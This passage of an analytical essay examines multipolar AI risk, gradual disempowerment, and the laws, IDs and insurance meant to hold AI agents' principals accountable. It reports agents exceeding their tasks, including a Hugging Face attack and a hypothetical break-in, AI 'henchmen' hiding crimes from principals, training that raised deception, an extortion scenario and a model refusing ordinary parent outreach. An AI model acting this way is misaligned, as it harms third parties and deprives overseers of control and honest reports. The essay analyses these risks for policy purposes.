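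His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to keep pace with rivals in self-improvement and still devote most of it to people's own goals. If a rival puts all of its 10 gigawatts into self-improvement, these companies need 10 gigawatts to keep pace, and 40 in total if three-quarters of their capacity is to be left for users.

Even that isn't enough unless users get the improvements quickly. Suppose the companies use 10 gigawatts for self-improvement and 30 to run users' agents, and test each new version for three months before releasing it. If capability doubles every two weeks, the internal systems get about 90 times as much out of each gigawatt as the users' agents do, so their 10 gigawatts are equivalent to about 900 gigawatts of users' agents. Users would have three-quarters of the electricity but only about 3 percent of the intelligence. The companies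 could restore the balance by releasing new versions immediately, but then billions of people would be using untested agents.

Zuckerberg says the simplest way to keep a balance would be for several labs to achieve self-improvement at about the same time. But he doubts that anyone could rely on superintelligences that people don't direct, even if there were several.

Millidge tentatively doubts that AI will improve as fast as a doubling every two weeks. Training a successor model takes three to six months today, so a three-month lead amounts to one generation at most. Past progress has also needed rapidly growing inputs, and new chips and power stations take months or years to build. He acknowledges that AIs might learn to improve without being retrained, which could be much quicker.

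He also expects weaker AIs to combine against a leader. By the same arithmetic, ten rivals that each have as much computing power as the leader can together outweigh it if its lead is worth less than a factor of ten, but not if its lead is worth a factor of 90.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models can limit a leader's power over everyone else, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. How much they help depends on how far they are behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on its index of general capability. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

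The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. On a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, open-weight models are about seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

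These figures may be too low. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run short of money, perhaps as soon as late 2026, and that their models will fall further behind three to nine months later. Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. In August, for example, Platformer reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of its potential cyberattack capabilities.

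A lag of a few months matters little while capability doubles once a year. But if progress sped up and the lag stayed the same in months, the gap in capability would become far larger, so a steady lag doesn't guarantee that power will stay spread out. Millidge argues that developers can make a singleton less likely by racing, even if they have no hope of winning, because a closer race gives the winner less time alone in front. However, racing also leaves all developers less time for testing.

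People with access to the same model can also have unequal computing power. Someone who downloads the best open-weight model may be able to run only one copy at home, while a large company runs a million.

### How competition rewards less supervision

Even if computing power stayed evenly spread, people might stop directing how it is used. Agents that wait for approval lose business to agents that don't, as happened with the two shops competing for bargains. Over many rounds, this can shift a whole economy toward agents that act without approval, even if people's preferences stay the same.

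Suppose 1 percent of agents work with little supervision, and in each round they gain 10 percent relative to the others, because customers and investors move to the firms that use them. There is one of them for every 99 supervised agents at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. They make up half of all agents when

1.1ⁿ = 99

which takes about 48 rounds. Another 48 rounds bring them to 99 percent. If a round is a year, people have 48 years to notice before the halfway point. If a round is a week, they have 11 months, and a law that takes two years to pass comes into force when more than 99 percent of agents are already working this way.

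The 10 percent advantage of leaving agents alone already subtracts losses from mistakes a supervisor would have caught, so it increases as agents make fewer mistakes. If the advantage is only 1 percent, reaching half takes about 460 rounds. A tax or insurance charge that cancels the advantage stops the process.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a general argument from evolution. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions because companies will customise them in different ways, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever works. He also expects managers to remove oversight for the sake of efficiency after months without a serious error. How far evolution goes depends on the number of generations, and a great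 many generations of AI could fit into one human lifetime.

Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AIs, by which he means AIs whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will do better whenever it can cheat undetected.

Customers could instead select for honesty by keeping the agents that are honest with them, much as people bred wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that were safe to live with. But customers would have to be able to recognise honesty, and Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread by being useful or merely by appearing useful.

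El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the people choosing can judge only by appearances. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most readers preferred. In one of the two training methods, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

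The trained models became somewhat more persuasive, winning up to 57.5 percent of comparisons with their untrained versions. But results got worse for nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The measures covered misleading sales claims, populist rhetoric, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

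Most of the changes were much smaller. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, about three more in every thousand. Its rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7 percent.

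Real people who compared product descriptions for El and Zou preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, so at least the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated readers. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can make a model less honest without anyone wanting that, but it leaves open how far the effect would go over many rounds and whether it would persist among readers who check the facts and remember who misled them.

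### Companies that can do without people

Agents with less supervision may still serve the people they work for well. Someone who leaves the accounts to a trusted accountant still controls the money, because they can dismiss the accountant. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how people might lose the ability to dismiss their agents.

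In his story, software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction and manufacturing, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

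Critch also tells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and with banks that automate instead of losing their customers, and it ends the same way. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and he catches up, so stopping any one person doesn't stop the group. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little while all the companies remain under competitive pressure.

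Readers of the story objected that it seems to assume what it is meant to prove. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, they argued, it would notice that the shareholders were running out of water and spend money on water. It would also warn the board and have good reason to help negotiate an agreement with other companies. Critch answers that every board tells its AI to move faster and ask fewer questions because the other boards are doing so. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree to do so.

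The objection is strong against the story's ending. Keeping people alive would cost a very rich economy little, so competition alone hardly explains why loyal AIs would let their owners die. The objection is weaker for people who own nothing, because nobody's agent has to care about someone who is neither an owner nor a customer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. Companies make what people want mainly because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If agents do that work, most people will lose their income, and companies will lose their main reason to make what people want, unless people get an income in some other way.

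People could become richer and still lose influence. Suppose total output grows tenfold while consumers' share of spending falls from 70 to 14 percent. People then consume twice as much but direct a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI companies used the other 86 percent to outbid people for land and energy, making food too expensive for them.

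They expect something similar in culture. A harmful ideology has so far needed living people to believe it and pass it on, which limits how much damage it can do to its believers. That limit disappears if AIs can spread the ideology among themselves.

User alignment alone doesn't solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen even when every AI follows its instructions. Even a perfectly loyal agent can bargain only with what its principal has to offer. If the principal has only labour that no employer wants, the agent will also lose most auctions for computing power.

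### Governments that can do without people

Dean Ball, who works on AI and political institutions at OpenAI, described the same change in government in a 2026 post giving his own views. Rulers have always needed people to fight, run the administration and pay taxes. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and taxes on data centres could meet those needs without most citizens' help. Ball warns that people can lose their influence even if they still vote.

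Soldiers and officials can limit a would-be dictator because he needs their cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that he has 200,000 fanatical supporters in a country of 10 million adults. If repression takes 500,000 soldiers, police officers and clerks, he must rely on 300,000 people who might refuse. If machines do nine-tenths of the work, he needs only 50,000 people and can choose the most fanatical.

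Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If the government treats soldiers' families too badly, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also disobey orders. A loyal AI soldier has no family and won't disobey unless someone trained it to.

The evidence about taxes is more mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil and still had human soldiers and officials afterwards, so it is weak evidence about a country that automates all its soldiers and officials at once.

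Redistribution could protect people's incomes but also make them more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, most people need its payments and it no longer needs their taxes.

Zuckerberg expects personal agents to help citizens stand up to governments. They could help people read budgets, find corruption and organise protests. But he would also give the American government early versions of new models while they are still in training, and says it might, for a time, use advanced systems before the public does. His purpose is to repair critical systems before attackers can use the models. However, a head start helps a government as much as it helps a company, and if progress became very fast, even a month could give officials a large advantage over citizens' agents.

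A developer could train agents to refuse illegal orders, which would partly replace the protection soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's idea of alignment, because a general is also a user with goals of his own. Zuckerberg allows for legal and safety limits, so the protection would depend on those limits and on who sets them.

Ball wants to keep any one actor or small group from dominating the rest, but he doesn't want power spread so widely that anyone can easily harm thousands or millions of people. He also points to the Hugging Face incident as a danger that decentralisation doesn't solve, since the agents there went beyond their tasks without any malicious person telling them to.

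### Whether people could change course

Advocates of many AIs can reply that having many at least allows for correction. If the first personal agents turn out badly, their successors can be better, whereas a singleton would have to be right the first time. Millidge observes that researchers in 2015 couldn't have made GPT-4 behave well without ever seeing a system like it, but developers managed reasonably well after a few years of trial and error with earlier models.

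This is a good argument as long as people notice the errors and still have the power to correct them. The Hugging Face attack was sudden and visible, and afterwards OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra. Platformer reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government for a way to slow development down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence, and such reactions count against that assumption.

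A slow loss of influence may never provoke a reaction like that, because no single day is much worse than the one before. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the companies that profit from automation to use their money to shape laws and public opinion. They propose measuring the loss, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much AIs spend without supervision. A law could then take effect automatically when the figures reach a threshold, which would help make up for how slowly legislatures act.

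A singleton would concentrate power all at once, while personal agents might never do so. But a balance of power among AIs, or among the companies that own them, isn't the same as a balance between them and everybody else. In 1215 the English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited his power over them but did little for the unfree peasants who worked their land. Many peasants gained more from the bargaining power they had after the Black Death, when so many workers had died that landlords needed those who remained and had to compete for them.

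Loyal agents could still give people some of that power back. If a billion agents are on their users' side, they can explain what is happening, organise boycotts and help voters agree on demands. This depends on who controls the agents' training, since a developer can change a billion of them with one update. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI, but he says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg's letter gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, but they don't answer to users, and Zuckerberg controls the company.

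### What a billion users would prove

Zuckerberg's argument that billions of users would prove personal agents loyal works fairly well for ordinary errands. If a billion people each give an agent ten errands and nobody finds a serious betrayal, the true rate of such betrayals on errands is probably below 3 in 10 billion. That assumes people would notice a betrayal, which is doubtful when even a bad price for a bicycle goes unnoticed. Good behavior on errands like booking dinner also doesn't show what an agent would do if it could take over a bank and nobody could stop it.

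People also adopt things they don't trust. A shopkeeper whose rivals all use unsupervised agents may use one because the shop would otherwise have to close. Platformer's column, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the rival company Anthropic, describes Meta's apps as hugely profitable but "more tolerated than they are admired". It adds that New Mexico has designated Meta a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Billions of people use those apps, but that doesn't show whether the apps serve them well.

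In the Meta letter, Zuckerberg says that developers will "by definition" have solved alignment if billions of people adopt and trust personal agents. This is true if adoption only counts when the trust is justified, but it is useless as a test, because counting users can't establish whether their trust is justified.

The systems that most need checking may also have no ordinary users. OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users had never tried the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Chan and Ortutay note that a Meta model had also recently hacked another company. Zuckerberg himself writes that an AI improving itself is directing its own goals, and he asks laboratories to watch such systems carefully. The public can't scrutinise a system that runs only inside a laboratory, even if many people use the agents it helps to design.

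In a better test, independent researchers would get copies of both the personal agents and the internal systems, and stage situations in which an agent could gain by deceiving its principal. They would have to make these situations convincing, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.

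## Finding and punishing those whose agents do harm

Societies let people trade, drive or hire a lawyer without first testing their honesty. They rely on catching and punishing some of those who do harm, which is the last of the seven conditions. Nobody can imprison or fine an agent, so the person behind it has to face the threat of punishment. A world of personal AGIs would resemble today's society scaled up only if police and courts could still find that person often enough.

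### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in "Crime and Punishment" (1968). In its simplest form, someone who weighs up a crime coolly will refrain if

p × F > G

where G is what he would gain, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that he will have to pay it. For a gain of $1,000, a 50 percent chance requires a penalty above $2,000. A 1 percent chance requires one above $100,000, which is more than many people could pay. If a court could seize only $20,000 from him, fines will deter him only if the chance is above 5 percent. Prison can deter people who own nothing, but few legislatures would lock someone up for many years over $1,000.

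Most people don't steal even when they could get away with it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that people obey the law partly because they respect it, and that agents without this respect may be more willing to break it. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when doing so benefits those principals. A henchman would still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But Becker's formula would describe a henchman almost exactly, though it is a rather crude description of people.

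In one scenario, set in 2028, criminals place an agent in a chat group for cryptocurrency enthusiasts. A 16-year-old boy shows the group that his $1,000 investment is now worth over $100,000. The agent identifies him from an old email address and purchased data, fabricates compromising images of him, and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90 percent of the money. He pays $90,000, which the agent passes on through a service that hides its origin. If police solved one such case in a hundred, the penalty would have to be worse than losing $9 million to deter the crime.

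Human accomplices sometimes help the police by testifying in return for a lighter sentence. O'Keefe and colleagues note that agents would have no selfish reason to do this, and that their owner might be able to erase their memories. Punishing the agents themselves would achieve little. A gang would collapse if it lost 99 of its 100 members, but an agent's owner could replace 99 lost copies by paying for some computing time.

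Borders reduce the chance of punishment further. If investigators identify the owner in a fifth of cases, and his government hands him over in a tenth of those, the chance of punishment is 2 percent. The penalty then has to be above $50,000 to deter a $1,000 theft.

Deterrence is weakest when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks her agent to find cheaper supplies, and it breaks into a wholesaler's computer to read the price list. She never considered committing a crime, so no penalty could have deterred her. Criminal law usually asks what the accused intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI henchman might hide its crimes from its own principal so that the principal can plausibly deny knowing about them, and an unscrupulous shopkeeper would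 prefer such an agent.

### Names and records for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls for ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can already reach, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when a court needs it, as internet providers now do in criminal investigations. Each running agent could also carry an ID with certificates stating, for example, which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it.

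IDs would help most with harms that are too small for anyone to investigate separately. An agent that cheats 100,000 people out of $10 each takes $1 million, but no victim will spend a day trying to recover $10. If every complaint contains the same ID, the police have a single million-dollar case. IDs could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, so that an owner couldn't hide a crime by dividing it into innocent-looking tasks. Chan and colleagues explain that today's identifiers don't do this well, because internet addresses change and several people may share one, while a login token works for only one service.

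However, criminals can steal IDs, or pay somebody with no money to register a thousand agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that uses biometrics to check the operator's identity and cryptography to prove which program is running. That should make it harder to steal an agent or secretly replace its code, but it doesn't help if the registered operator is a front man.

The certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because the operators of less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek certification.

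IDs can also harm honest people. They could discourage whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous, and a leak of activity records could show thieves which agents are worth attacking.

An ID system works when the other party, such as a bank, can refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID. The boy in the extortion scenario didn't have that option, because the agent contacted him and he couldn't make it identify itself. The best chance of catching its owners would come when they tried to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money at a business that checks customers' identities.

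### Making principals pay

In many countries, an employer has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer didn't order it. If the same rule applied to agents, the shopkeeper would have to compensate the wholesaler for the break-in. That would give her a reason to choose a careful agent, even though she couldn't have foreseen this particular crime.

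The incentive is limited by what she owns. If her agent could do $2 million of damage and she has $5,000, she risks only $5,000, and the victims bear the rest. Compulsory insurance, which many countries already require for drivers, would cover the victims' losses and could also make her more careful. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $2 million of damage in a year, a fair premium is $200. An agent with a tenth of that risk should cost $20 to insure, so she would save $180 a year by choosing it.

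But the insurer has to know which agent is safer. If it charges $200 for both, she saves nothing by choosing the safer one and no longer risks even her $5,000. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion of this problem among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Sceptics pointed out that insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved companies' security much. Policies written for AI are starting to appear, but nobody knows yet whether insurers will get good enough data to reward safer behaviour.

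Agents that share a base model would be especially hard to insure. An insurer with a million customers who each pay $200 a year collects $200 million, enough to pay the 100 claims of $2 million each it expects. If a flaw in the base model makes 10,000 of its customers' agents cause $2 million of damage each, the claims come to $20 billion, or a hundred years of premiums. A government would probably have to guarantee the insurer against such a disaster.

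Other workshop participants were more optimistic that existing rules for employers and companies could be adapted to private owners of agents. Few of them disputed that liability will restrain a government's agents less than it restrains human officials, who may fear prison or disgrace. The police will also still have to find deliberate criminals, because liability does little to stop people who won't buy insurance and will hide their assets.

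### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If an agent refuses to commit a crime, nobody has to catch its owner. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, and call such agents law-following AIs. Human agents already have a similar duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues as explaining that the law holds human agents responsible for their own offences partly so that principals can't profit by pushing harm onto others.

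Programmers no longer have to translate each law into code, as earlier writers usually assumed they would, because AI models can read statutes and court decisions. Some developers already instruct their agents to obey the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for requiring AI agents to follow the law when the agents work for governments. In a second scenario, set in 2032, a president facing a difficult election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues would make government agents pass a test of whether they follow the law before they could be used. They are less sure about private agents, because strict licensing could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. Milder rules might require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow, or let people cancel a bad contract that an AI henchman had persuaded them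 to sign.

These rules would have to overcome strong demand for henchmen. A principal loses something each time an agent refuses, so some people will look for one that doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues also stress that current training methods often fail, so an agent may break the law even when both its developer and its owner want it to obey.

An agent also needs a way to decide what is legal when the law is unclear. It could predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore factors such as the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or getting a pardon. Otherwise it might conclude that a crime is legal because its principal would get away with it.

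It is also unclear how strictly agents should follow the law. Suppose a town requires a permit to sell home-made jam, but hardly anyone gets one because the council never checks. If everyone's agent refused to advertise jam without a permit, the agents would suddenly be enforcing a rule that the council may never have meant to enforce. The scholars in Cambridge discussed similar worries about traffic and privacy laws. They also considered an agent that learns that men commit more violent crimes and so refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman. That refusal might itself break the law against discrimination.

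Requiring agents to follow the law is a partial compromise between user alignment and the protection of other people. In the Meta letter, Zuckerberg complains about developers that impose their own values on users, citing a model that refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. A law-following agent would help. In a democracy, elected legislators would decide what the agent refused to do, which is easier to defend than leaving the choice to a company's staff. This approach would also fit the legal limits that Zuckerberg accepts.

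The compromise does nothing about harm that is legal. An agent could still shift a risk onto its owner's neighbours if no law forbids it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that such cases may become more common, because some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of capable agents might learn to get round rules meant to stop people from manipulating financial markets.

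Laws can also be unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws have more legitimacy than a developer's values because democracies make them. But Zuckerberg wants to give agents to billions of people worldwide, many of whom live under dictatorships. A dissident's agent that obeyed local law might refuse to help her organise a protest.

### Supervised marketplaces

Agents could also trade in marketplaces that have their own rules and penalties. An operator could require an ID from every trader, keep complete records and cancel fraudulent deals. If it held a $5,000 deposit from each trader and caught one fraud in ten, it would deter frauds worth less than $500 without help from a court. It could also ban offenders, which would increase the penalty as long as they couldn't return under another name.

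Chan and colleagues suggest giving websites separate "agent channels", so that operators could apply special rules to agents, or shut them out in an emergency, without affecting human visitors. They admit that this would achieve little if few agents used the channels, and suggest attracting agents with faster and more reliable access. That may have to happen soon, because agents are getting better at using ordinary websites and will have less reason to switch.

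Dishonest traders have reason to avoid supervision, and so do honest ones if it is expensive. If a marketplace charges a 2 percent fee and two businesses have traded happily for years, their agents can save the fee by dealing directly.

Reid and colleagues show how control weakens as agents deal with more outsiders. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change or remove any of them. Organisations that send agents into a shared marketplace can agree on common rules, but none controls the others' agents, and their interests may conflict. In open environments, controls depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

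They designed their framework for organisations and assume that at least one agent in any interaction belongs to one. They don't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, or cases in which a human principal breaks agreed rules. Both would be common in a world of personal AGIs. If Anna's agent cheats Ben's in a private deal, there is no employer to discipline Anna's agent and no marketplace to keep its deposit.

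### Private agents and downloaded models

Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode, which he compares to the encryption in WhatsApp. This would make offenders harder to catch, though probably by less than it first seems, because most crimes affect someone outside the private conversation. A bank can record the payments an agent requests, and a shop can record an attack on its website. The law could therefore protect what people tell their agents while requiring that the agents' dealings with others be traceable.

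That wouldn't help much against someone preparing a biological attack, since the first visible step might be the release of the disease. It would also leave some accidents unexplained. If Ben's agent ruined Anna's business, the reason might be in a conversation that only Ben can open. He would probably show it to the court if he were innocent and delete it if he were guilty. A law could require his agent to keep an encrypted record that Ben must unlock if a court orders it, and let the court draw its own conclusions if the record is missing. Meta could still keep its promise, since only Ben would have the key.

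Agents that follow the law could make privacy easier to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if governments could trust private agents to behave lawfully, they would have less reason to search or monitor people. A cryptographic proof like the one in *Binding Agent ID* might in principle show that someone is running an approved agent without revealing what they have told it.

All of these duties are much harder to impose on people who run open-weight models. They can remove a model's safeguards, give it no ID and keep no records, and no company is running it for them. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that open-weight models and millions of agents are already widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. It concludes that regulating the leading laboratories can't deal with the risks from these models and agents. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on open models and says Meta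 will soon release some again.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider making it an offence to possess or use a henchman, which would put the duty on the person running it. But police would rarely find a henchman on a home computer unless it did something noticeable, so by Becker's formula the penalty would have to be very large to deter people.

They also discuss building AI chips that run only certified agents, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. Most advanced AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, so this restriction could stop someone from running a million henchmen even if it missed a person with one at home. However, whoever issued the certificates could decide what everybody's agents are allowed to do, which is the kind of central power Zuckerberg wants to prevent.

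### Defenders who have to obey the law

The balance-of-power argument assumes that well-behaved agents can stop badly behaved ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* questions whether the law would let them. A defensive AI that does what its owners intend has to stay within the law, because its owners are liable if it doesn't. If Ben's agent traces an attack to a computer in another city, it generally can't legally break into that computer to stop the attack, while the attacker can ignore the law and break into as many computers as they like.

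The essay adds that the public would probably react badly to an AI that broke the law, and that the reaction would be stronger the more powerful the AI was. In the extreme case it describes, a defensive AI couldn't break the law even slightly without first taking over the world, because the reaction would be so strong.

One reply is that governments can do things that private people can't. A court can authorise police to access or seize a computer, and a legislature can give police new powers if those are inadequate. These legal powers, together with the extra computing power that Zuckerberg expects defenders to have, should outweigh the handicap in most cases within one country.

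Legal powers are less useful if they take too long to exercise. If a judge needs two hours to approve each search and the attacker moves to a new computer every ten minutes, the attacker will have moved twelve times before the police can search. A warrant that covered the attacking agent wherever it went would fix this within the judge's country. The police would need another government's help to search computers abroad, and that government might be slow to give it or might be protecting the attacker.

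The ban on striking back also helps defenders. Attackers can pose as someone else, so an agent free to retaliate might destroy an innocent person's business. Giving public authorities faster legal powers is therefore better than letting every private agent act as police. But a government with powerful agents and broad powers to enter people's computers could abuse them, which is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues care most about whether the government's agents follow the law.

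### Agent law in 2026

Governments have adopted very few of these proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside the authority its principal gave it. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating a task to an agent. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

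General laws still apply to people who use agents. Someone who tells an agent to commit extortion is guilty of extortion, and the victim of a harmful agent can often sue its principal. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, so an agent's payment from a bank account can usually be traced to someone. European law also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could provide an ID at the same time.

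In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this prediction hasn't come true. Legislators therefore can't assume that people will wait for better laws before using agents.
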